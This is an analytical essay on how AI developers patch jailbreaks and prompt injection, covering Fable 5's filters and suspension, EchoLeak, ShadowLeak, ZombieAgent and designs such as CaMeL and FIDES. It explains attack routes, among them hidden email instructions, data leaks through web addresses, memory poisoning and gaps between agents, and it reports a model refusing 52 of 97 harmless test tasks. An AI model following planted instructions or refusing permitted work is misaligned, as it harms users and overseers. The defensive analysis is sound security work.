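The three trained defences may have failed because training on known attacks doesn't work against unknown ones, or because the training examples were too much alike. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They say that defences of this type learn to ignore injections written in the styles they trained on, which came from a handful of templates.

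An obvious remedy is to have a program invent new attacks for the training set. He and colleagues tried this in a pilot experiment with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The program was rewarded only for success, so once it had found something that worked it mostly produced more of the same, and its attacks ended up concentrated on two templates. The model trained on these examples gave mixed results:

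| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen fixed attacks, average success | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| One family of unseen attacks | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| An adaptive attack | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack present | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The training stopped some attacks that it had never included, and the average success rate of unseen attacks fell by about two fifths. He and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in presenting this as a failure to improve robustness against unseen strategies. However, the training also made the model noticeably worse at its job. It made the model more vulnerable to one family of attacks too, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed. The result for the adaptive attack is less certain than the others because it covers only 40 cases. The attack succeeded in 23 of them before training and 16 afterwards.

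To get more variety, He and colleagues also rewarded the attacking program for using strategies unlike its earlier ones. Over five rounds, the success rate of attacks from an unseen family fell from 50% to 20% against models trained on the more varied examples. Without the reward for variety, it rose from 20% to 25%. Both changes fit the theory, but the final rates were only five points apart, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

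Their finished defence also makes the model explain, before each action, how the action follows from what the user asked for. This isn't really attack recognition, and however often an attacker rewords an injection, he can't change the user's request. In the pilot, adding this kind of reasoning reduced the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to about 4%, and that of the adaptive attack from 40% to 27.5%. The finished version combines the reasoning with more varied training. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, and the averages for the two models tested were 2.92% and 3.75%.

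These results are much better than those Nasr and colleagues obtained for the older trained defences, and they suggest that training can protect against attacks well beyond the examples if the examples are varied enough. But He and colleagues tested their own defence, on small models, against six attacks they had chosen. Opus 5 did well against one automated attacker and badly against another, and nobody has shown that the new defence wouldn't also do badly against a different attacker.

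Attackers can also contribute to the reported attacks. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can corrupt the retraining in Rapid Response this way, so that the new filter blocks harmless prompts of their choice or lets through jailbreaks that carry a particular mark.

### What a patch can be said to have stopped

A company that says it has patched a jailbreak may mean that the reported prompt no longer works, that close variants no longer work either, or that its filter now resists kinds of attack nobody has tried on it.

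Retraining should nearly always block the reported prompt, and the developer can easily check this by resending the prompt after every change to the filter.

Close variants are harder, but she can still get a useful estimate. She can use a language model to write as many as she wants, keep some out of the training set, and measure how many of those get through. Peng and colleagues' results suggest a good patch stops the great majority. However, her estimate will apply to the kinds of variants her language model tends to write, and an attacker may use a different model or write them himself.

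She can't sample new kinds of attack, but she can simulate meeting one by leaving a known kind out of training and then testing on it. Such experiments show some protection, as the average in He and colleagues' pilot did, so training on reported attacks stops some unreported ones. It may also make others easier. The share it stops depends on which attacks come next, and attackers can look for ones it doesn't stop.

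The distinction between a reported attack, its variants and new kinds of attack hardly matters for SQL injection, because a parameterised query stops all three. After retraining a filter, the developer can confirm that it blocks the reported prompt and estimate how many variants of that prompt it blocks.

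## What happened when deployed AI products were patched?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The company offered the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 therefore had learned filters to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter detected one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

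The filters had done well in testing. People competing for rewards had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Another tester sent single messages asking for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic still thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It wanted to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them on a large scale.

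### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day.

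Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, the model had also written code showing how to exploit it.

Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but denied that it had exposed any ability unique to Fable 5. In the company's tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Amazon or the government could check the claim because it is specific and both had seen the report.

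The company trained a new filter anyway, to target the behaviour in the report. It says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

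This is close to the 99% defence that Willison was arguing about, except that the figure covers only one technique, which Amazon's researchers reported. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on or how much they varied. An attacker could repeat the technique until it worked, but Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help.

The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The repair to the login page had no such side effect, and it helped honest visitors with names like O'Brien.

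In its 12 June statement, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It wrote that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of the most advanced models. That follows fairly directly from Anthropic's view that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. In its 30 June account, the company repeated that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. The government allowed Fable 5 to return with a patch that Anthropic itself rated below 100%.

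### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately makes its filters block many requests that it considers likely to be harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. After the model's return, Anthropic published the categories that it uses for cybersecurity:

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
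| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, writing secure code, fixing known flaws | Allow, though the margin catches some |

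("Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders have a use for the activity.)

The margin is supposed to make small failures harmless. If a jailbreak only just gets past the filter, the attacker probably obtains something that Anthropic was blocking out of caution. Anthropic says this was true of Amazon's finding and of every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June. It says Amazon's bypass got the model to do routine defensive work.

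This reasoning assumes that requests lie on a line from harmless to harmful, with the filter's boundary set well toward the harmless side. If the filter's errors are small, it still blocks a dangerous request that it scores as somewhat too safe. But the errors can also be large, as they were for the bundles of files that Prompt Guard 2 scored as almost certainly harmless. A wide margin therefore protects against requests that the filter scores slightly wrong, but much less against dangerous requests that it scores as clearly harmless.

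Anthropic allows for this. Its account also describes jailbreaks that go past the margin. Some reach one specific harmful behaviour, while universal jailbreaks reach a whole class of them. Anthropic relies on other measures against these, such as training the model to refuse and looking for patterns of misuse afterwards. It keeps records of Fable 5 conversations for 30 days partly for that purpose, even for business customers.

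The categories also make it harder to say what a failure is. Whether finding a software flaw counts as high-risk depends on whether other available models can find it too, whereas the specification for a database query doesn't depend on what other databases can do. If a competitor releases a better model, an answer that would be a serious failure today may be acceptable next year, even though neither the answer nor the filter has changed.

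By these categories, the July patch is an odd repair. It closed a gap in the margin, the material that Anthropic wanted to block but didn't consider dangerous. The filter now also blocks more debugging, which the company lists as benign. That may have been a sensible tradeoff to get the product back, but it is hard to tell whether users became any safer.

### Later changes to the filters

At launch, Fable 5 passed almost all questions about biology to the older model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that dangerous and beneficial research can be very hard to tell apart. People who make live vaccines have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic chose to release the model with a crude filter and refine the filter later, rather than hold the model back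 while it built a more precise one.

Anthropic released the refined version on 7 August. It had first rewritten the rules in the filter's constitution and described the harmless uses in detail. It then consulted experts, produced new training data from the new rules and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results or understand their symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5.

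Some of this improvement probably comes from a filter that makes finer distinctions, and some comes from new rules about what the filter should let through. The 85% figure doesn't separate the two. If Fable 5 had answered a question about symptoms in June, it would have breached the margin, but Anthropic wanted the same answer in August. The filter's error rates before and after the change therefore aren't directly comparable, because the definition of an error changed.

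It is harder to tell how often the filters miss harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter "would still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could serve harmful or legitimate purposes, but it gives no miss rate for either the old or the new filter. A filter that blocks fewer requests could easily miss more dangerous ones, so the 85% reduction is good news only if the miss rate hasn't risen much.

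The cybersecurity filters changed again in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic widened the margin once more because the new model is more capable. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that, according to the company, the new model's safeguards nevertheless produce 60% fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic also found no evidence of a jailbreak in the "critical" class, the highest on a severity scale it has proposed for the industry.

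A wider margin should block more harmless requests, but the filter may also have become much better at recognising them, so both claims can be true. The claims could also depend on how false positives are defined. Anthropic's system card describes them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". The filter is arguably intended to block a harmless request that falls inside the margin, so blocking it might not count as a false positive. A company could then reduce its false positives by widening the margin, while still blocking the same harmless requests. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but the 60% would be more informative alongside a count of all the harmless requests that the filters blocked.

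### Old jailbreaks on new models

Tests of new models against old attacks are more encouraging. The company 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and runs its catalogue of them against each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

0DIN sells a scanner that checks models for such weaknesses, and Hall's article advertises it. The company gains if customers worry about jailbreaks, so its report of a falling count is probably more trustworthy than the warnings around it.

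The last figure isn't comparable with the other two, because the suspension cut the test short. Hall treats 11 as a minimum and expected it to rise once the model came back. He doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how much of it 0DIN had tried on Fable 5, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the count. It is also unclear how the company counted requests that Fable 5 passed on to Opus 4.8, which was vulnerable to 91 of the jailbreaks.

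Still, the fall from 130 to 91 suggests that Anthropic's fixes mostly last from one model to the next. This was uncertain because retraining can undo earlier fixes. A few old jailbreaks could have stopped working and then started again without this showing in the totals, but there can't have been many unless Anthropic fixed even more of the others.

The catalogue can't show how a model will do against a jailbreak that isn't in it. Amazon's report had reached the government within three days of Fable 5's release. Hall, writing on 16 June, blamed the suspension on a different jailbreak, published by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator and spread widely online. Anthropic's later account names only the one Amazon reported. By either account, a new jailbreak caused trouble almost immediately, even though the count of known jailbreaks was small.

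### EchoLeak

Fable 5's troubles came from jailbreaks. In two well-documented cases, companies patched prompt injection flaws in products that read people's email.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal private data through it by sending a single email, without anyone clicking on anything. The flaw, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

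The attack had to get past several defences. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the email evaded a learned filter that Microsoft uses to detect prompt injections, then got round a separate, more conventional defence that removes links. A second layer helps only if the attacker can't find a gap in each, and Aim Labs had plenty of time to search for them.

Microsoft took about four months to finish the repair. *EchoLeak* (2025) reports initial work in April and a complete fix on Microsoft's servers in May, before Aim Labs made the flaw public in June. Progress patched the first MOVEit flaw within 48 hours, though it had to hurry because criminals were already exploiting the flaw. A programmer who finds a badly built query also knows at once what to write in its place.

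TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the vulnerability and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft's official description, "AI command injection", doesn't show whether the company retrained the filter, corrected the rule about links or changed something else. A programmer can inspect a rule about links and work out which links it still allows. If Microsoft retrained the filter instead, the exact email from Aim Labs presumably no longer works, but another wording might.

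Even a perfect repair to Copilot would not fix the general problem. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the attack an extended variant of one that had already appeared in a dozen products. In his view, any system is exposed to it if it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. "Fully mitigated" therefore describes only one attack route in Copilot.

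The researchers who found EchoLeak suggested something like a specification. They said that an email from an outsider without privileges shouldn't be able to relate to privileged data. A programmer could enforce this sensible principle by keeping the email and the data apart, but an assistant that gives both to the same model has no line of code where the principle applies.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

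The second case shows that a patch outside the model can also fail. Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that researches a topic and writes a report, and users can let it read their email. The security company Radware found that a hidden instruction in an email could make Deep Research send private information to an attacker. Radware's *ShadowLeak* claims that the attack got past Deep Research's safety training and succeeded every time.

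Radware (2025) says it reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

In September Radware reported a new attack, ZombieAgent. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026), the attack got round the protections that OpenAI had introduced against ShadowLeak. It could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that the theft continued in later conversations. It could spread to people whose addresses it found in the inbox.

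The protection seems to have been a fixed rule. An attacker can steal information by getting an assistant to add it to a web address and then open that address, because whoever runs the website can see the request. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI therefore barred ChatGPT from modifying any address it received. The ZombieAgent attack extracted data without breaking this rule.

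OpenAI's rule apparently worked as designed, and the attack did not need to fool a filter, but the rule covered too little. A rule comparable to the guarantee of a parameterised query would require the requests ChatGPT sends to strangers' websites to be the same whatever the user's private emails contain. OpenAI's rule blocked one way for the emails to affect the requests but left another possible.

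This is like a SQL developer responding to a report by improving the escaping. When a safeguard is in ordinary code, people can read it and reason about what it allows, but someone still has to do that reasoning and choose the right property to enforce.

The stronger rule would prevent such leaks, but it would also make ChatGPT refuse much of what people want from it. For example, if a friend recommends a restaurant by email and the user asks ChatGPT to find its opening hours, the search has to depend on what the email says, which the rule would forbid.

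OpenAI released a fix for ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, about three months after the report. In January it published *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which doesn't mention ZombieAgent but describes a stricter check on links. A separate program, which has no access to anyone's conversations, builds an index of addresses it finds on the public web. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, ordinary code checks whether the address is in the index. If it isn't, ChatGPT looks for another source or the user sees a warning.

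OpenAI had considered a list of trusted websites and rejected it as insufficient. Many reputable sites can redirect visitors to another site, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people might click through them without thinking. Checking the exact address avoids the first problem and probably reduces the second.

OpenAI says the check is aimed at "one specific guarantee", that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through an address. But its argument is partly about likelihood. An address that was public before the conversation began is "much less likely" to contain the user's secrets, which doesn't prove that no request can reveal them. OpenAI also says that a page may still contain false statements or harmful instructions, and that the agent may still be misled by them.

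OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) extends the same thinking to other actions. It says that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one has become as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like an ordinary message about staff records and worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says safety training stops most attempts it knows of to steal information from a conversation. For the rest, it tries to detect when the assistant is about to send such information to a third party, and either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

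Radware complains that AI companies' safeguards are mostly "rule-based and reactive", and recommends that organisations monitor what their agents do. It has a commercial interest in this view, because it is seeking customers for a product that protects agents. Its press release on ZombieAgent also says that attackers are "already exploiting" the lack of visibility into such agents (Radware, 2026), though the release's legal notice lists this claim among its forward-looking statements. ZombieAgent does show that OpenAI's first repair was reactive. But the rule's flaw was that it was too narrow, and a filter that monitors behaviour would again face the problem of attacks that nobody has seen.

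### OpenAI's search for its own failures

In all these cases, an outsider found the flaw and the company then repaired it. OpenAI has tried to shorten this process for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, by finding attacks itself. It trained a language model to write prompt injections against the agent and let it practise in a simulator. This attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't publish. According to OpenAI, it found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, and some of its attacks led the agent through dozens or even hundreds of steps.

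The email that made the agent send the user's resignation came from this program. In December 2025 OpenAI responded to a new class of such attacks with an update for all Atlas users. The update replaced the agent's main model with one whose parameters OpenAI had trained against these attacks, and changed some of the software and instructions around the model to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI says it also feeds attacks by real criminals into the same process when it finds them.

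Finding attacks early lets OpenAI respond before anyone falls victim, but it does little against attacks the program misses. Gray Swan's two automated attackers had very different success rates against the same model, so a defence trained against one attacker may still do badly against another. OpenAI's attacker may well be better than most, but outsiders can't tell from the December account how much of the danger it covers.

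They can't tell how much the update achieved, either. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent recognised the resignation email as an injection and warned the user. That shows the patch works on an attack that OpenAI already had. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced the number of successful injections. The company presumably has such figures, since it could run the old and new models against the same attacks.

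OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that this raised the question of whether AI agents can ever operate safely across the open web.

The company's advice to users partly answers it. The company recommends letting the agent work without being logged in to their accounts whenever a task allows it, checking carefully before confirming a purchase or an email, and giving the agent narrow tasks rather than telling it to read their email and do whatever is necessary. Keeping the agent logged out works even if the new model fails, because an agent that isn't logged in to a user's email can't send her resignation from it.

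## Can system design give LLM applications a fix that holds for every input?

Keeping an agent logged out is one way to prepare for a model that fails. A more general way is to assume that an attacker can make the model write anything, and to use ordinary code to limit what happens next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this into a rule that once an LLM has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they ask which more limited agents can.

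Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023 was an early attempt. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads text written by strangers, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this pattern into a system, CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, described it as the first mitigation he had seen presented as providing strong guarantees.

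### One request, step by step

Suppose the user of the email assistant writes: "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His address is in the notes." The supplier from the earlier example can edit the notes and has added some hidden text. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The privileged model receives the request, but not the notes, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line requires somebody to read the notes, the interpreter gives them to the quarantined model and stores the answer under a name such as `address`. The privileged model never receives the answer itself.
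3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it gets the notes' label.
4. Before each action, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. If the action breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

The program might look like this:

```
notes    = get_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
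filename = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch_file(filename)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

If the hidden text contains an instruction to forward every confidential email to the supplier, the quarantined model may well try to follow it. But the model can only return text, which the interpreter stores as an address or a filename. The program has no line that forwards email, and the notes can't add one.

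The supplier could instead replace Bob's address with his own. The program would then run exactly as written and send him the document. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in the Dual LLM pattern, and Willison says it was new to him. The labels are meant to prevent this attack. A policy might allow `send_email` only if the user already trusts the recipient's address. She doesn't already trust the supplier's address, so the interpreter stops and prompts her.

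A policy can also depend on who may read the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the rule. Let *R(x)* be the set of people who may read *x*. If the assistant makes *z* out of *x* and *y*, then

```
R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)
```

and it may send *z* only to people in *R(z)*. If Ana, Bob and Carla may read a contract, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read a budget, a summary of both can go only to Bob and Carla. The interpreter doesn't need to understand the summary to enforce this.

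### What the code guarantees

Let *u* be the user's request and *d* everything that strangers have written. The privileged model writes its program *P* from *u* before any software opens *d*, so *P* can't depend on *d*. For the same reason, a visitor's text can't affect the structure of a parameterised query. If the program contains branches, such as "if Bob asked for two documents, send both", *d* can affect which branch the interpreter takes but can't create a new one.

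The design therefore guarantees that, whatever the notes contain, the assistant takes only actions that the program provides for, and that every action either satisfies the policy or waits for a person's approval. According to Kolluri and colleagues, designs of this kind assume that the user, the privileged model and the tools are trustworthy, that the labels are right, and that somebody has written the correct policy. The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, so a privileged model that misunderstands the request can still write the wrong program.

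The guarantee does not depend on how often an attacker can fool the quarantined model, which can be as easy to fool as any other LLM.

Suppose the developer's policy checks the "to" field of an email but not the "cc" field, and someone reports that an attacker used "cc" to get a copy. The developer extends the check to "cc". This repair is complete for the same reasons as the login page's. The mistake was in one place, the new rule covers every address and every wording, and the developer can search the other tools for unchecked ways of sending data out, such as calendar invitations. She also doesn't have to worry that the change has weakened an unrelated part of the policy, as she would after retraining a filter.

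The specification is harder to write than in SQL, though. The rule that the user's text must not affect the structure of the command is right for almost every database query, but rules about who may receive which document vary between companies and change when an employee leaves. A policy can also be too narrow, as OpenAI's first rule about web addresses was.

### String-joining again

A mistake from 2026 resembles SQL injection even more closely. Many products now use one agent to coordinate several others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built such a system and ran CaMeL on every agent. They asked the coordinator to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

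The coordinator's program put the summary into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent:

```
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: {summary}")
```

The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outsider. The system as a whole had no guarantee, even though each agent had kept its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this problem if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

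Their repair is in effect a parameterised query for agents. The coordinator now sends an instruction and a separate set of named values. The receiving agent's privileged model can use these values by name but can't read them. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned.

They then attacked five models in 949 test cases each. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. With CaMeL on each agent separately, the rate was 0.2%, and all the remaining successes used the gap between agents. With the repair, no attacks succeeded.

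GPT-5.5 without CaMeL also had a failure rate of zero in this test. By the 3/*n* rule, 949 clean trials only rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, for either system. But there is also an argument that covers every possible text in the database, and it applies to the repaired system but not to GPT-5.5 alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as general robustness.

### Other designs

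CaMeL's privileged model has to plan everything in advance, which is awkward if the user asks the assistant to complete today's tasks from her to-do list, because the right actions depend on what the list contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planning model work one step at a time. Untrusted text stays hidden behind names, as in CaMeL, but the planning model can choose to read it. If it does, the system labels all the model's later decisions as untrusted, and the code refuses actions that the policy reserves for trusted decisions. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the text in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction.

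Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, some of them much simpler:

| Pattern | What the code enforces | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Which listed action it picks, if he can alter the request |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its actions before reading untrusted text | The content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
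| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | How the system treats his own document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | The text behind the name |
| Code then execute (as in CaMeL) | The plan is a program | Values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the deletion |

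The more an assistant can do, the more an attacker can still change. If a user asks a plan-then-execute assistant to send her boss today's schedule, someone who can write to her shared calendar can't make the assistant send an extra email, but can change the schedule her boss reads.

### What the guarantee costs

Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack, with planted injections. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that an undefended system completed 84% of the tasks when Debenedetti and colleagues tested it. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task completion from designs like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%.

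Others have measured larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, the system that the paper introduces, completed 59. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, and researchers comparing a rival system with their own may not get the rival's best performance.

Without the policy checks, however, much of the protection disappears. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also introduces a competing system, reran CaMeL with its checks switched off. In one category of attack, 138 of 141 attempts succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attempt but completed far fewer tasks. Costa and colleagues also found that practical injections got past every design they tested, including their own, when they turned the policy checks off. Fixing the plan in advance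 therefore provides only part of the protection, and the policy checks that provide the rest also block a lot of legitimate work.

Better models seem to lose less performance when they have to plan ahead. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on a benchmark of professional tasks shared between several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The repair for communication between agents lowered the rate for those two by less than one further point. These tests used no policies beyond the fixed plan, so they don't measure how much adding policies would lower the completion rate. Fable 5's results on AgentDojo tasks split between agents are harder to interpret, since it refused 52 of 97 harmless requests, perhaps because it recognised a security test.

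Some tasks hardly fit the design. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, and suggests that CaMeL can't handle tasks that develop beyond the initial request. An agent that operates a computer through the screen has a similar difficulty, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the privileged model write a plan for everything the screen might show. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

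A developer can also accept a defence that doesn't stop every attack. Progent, a system that checks each action against rules about tools and their arguments, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The protected agent completed slightly fewer tasks than the unprotected one when there was no attack (76.3% compared with 79.4%), but more when there was. Some attacks still succeeded even though Progent's checks are deterministic, so deterministic checks alone don't guarantee that every attack will fail.

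### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these comparisons are unfair to designs with guarantees. Undefended agents in benchmarks act without asking anyone, but agents in real products usually ask the user to approve anything consequential, partly because of prompt injection. A fair comparison would count user approvals for both defended and undefended agents.

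They did this on AgentDojo, assuming that the user approves whatever a legitimate task needs. The ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential action. The others had to ask only when an action broke the policy. These are the results with OpenAI's model o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed over all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
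| Ordinary agent with labels and a policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, tells the planning model what the policies are so that the model can look for a way to do the task without breaking them.

By this count, the guarantee saves the user work, especially when the right actions don't depend on anything a stranger wrote. On a second benchmark, where agents posted comments or voted on posts on imitation websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and never asked the user for approval. With each of the four models, it also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because the planted instructions no longer distracted it.

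Even Prudentia could not finish about 40% of AgentDojo's tasks without a person's approval, and people who are asked to approve less may not make better choices. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a whole email instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But an endorsed email counts as trusted, so if the user endorses the supplier's email without noticing the white text, the attacker's instruction becomes trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work.

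### A check on the way out

A much simpler safeguard is to let the model answer freely and have code check the answer. In April 2026, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues) compared nine configurations, including one with no defence. The researchers gave a model three secrets, including an access token, and had an automated attacker make ten attempts per round to extract them. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

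An input defence that combined a list of patterns with a learned filter failed after 39 rounds. Defences that relied on instructions to the model failed after between 49 and 277 rounds. The two configurations that held were a check that blocked any answer containing text from the secret instructions, and a combination of that check with all the other defences. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so one of these numbers must be wrong.)

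The result is less informative than it looks, because the check and the program that counted leaks both searched answers for exact pieces of the secret text. If the model had put the access token into a simple code, or spelled it out with a space after each character, the check would have let the answer through and the program would have counted no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss reworded and encoded secrets. The test's design therefore made a score of zero almost certain, and they would have learned little from millions more attacks.

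The check guarantees that the answer never contains these exact characters, and a developer can see this from the code. But she wants to prevent a stranger from learning the token, and the check doesn't guarantee that. An attacker can sometimes learn about a secret from which questions the model refuses, even if the model never prints it. Deep and colleagues saw this happen with other defences.

They suggest adding a language model to catch reworded leaks, but accept that nobody can make this check fully deterministic. Their better suggestion is to keep the token in a separate program that performs the sensitive operation itself, so the model never receives the token and can't reveal it in any form.

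### Harm within the rules

A guarantee about permitted actions doesn't help if those actions are enough to do the damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits to two seemingly innocuous commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. A planted instruction could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. To prevent this, the plan would also have to specify which files the commands apply to and where those files may go.

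Users can also hand over control themselves. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the reruns reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, one tool at a time. With the policy off, an attacker who could edit the file could then use any of those tools, even though the plan came only from the user.

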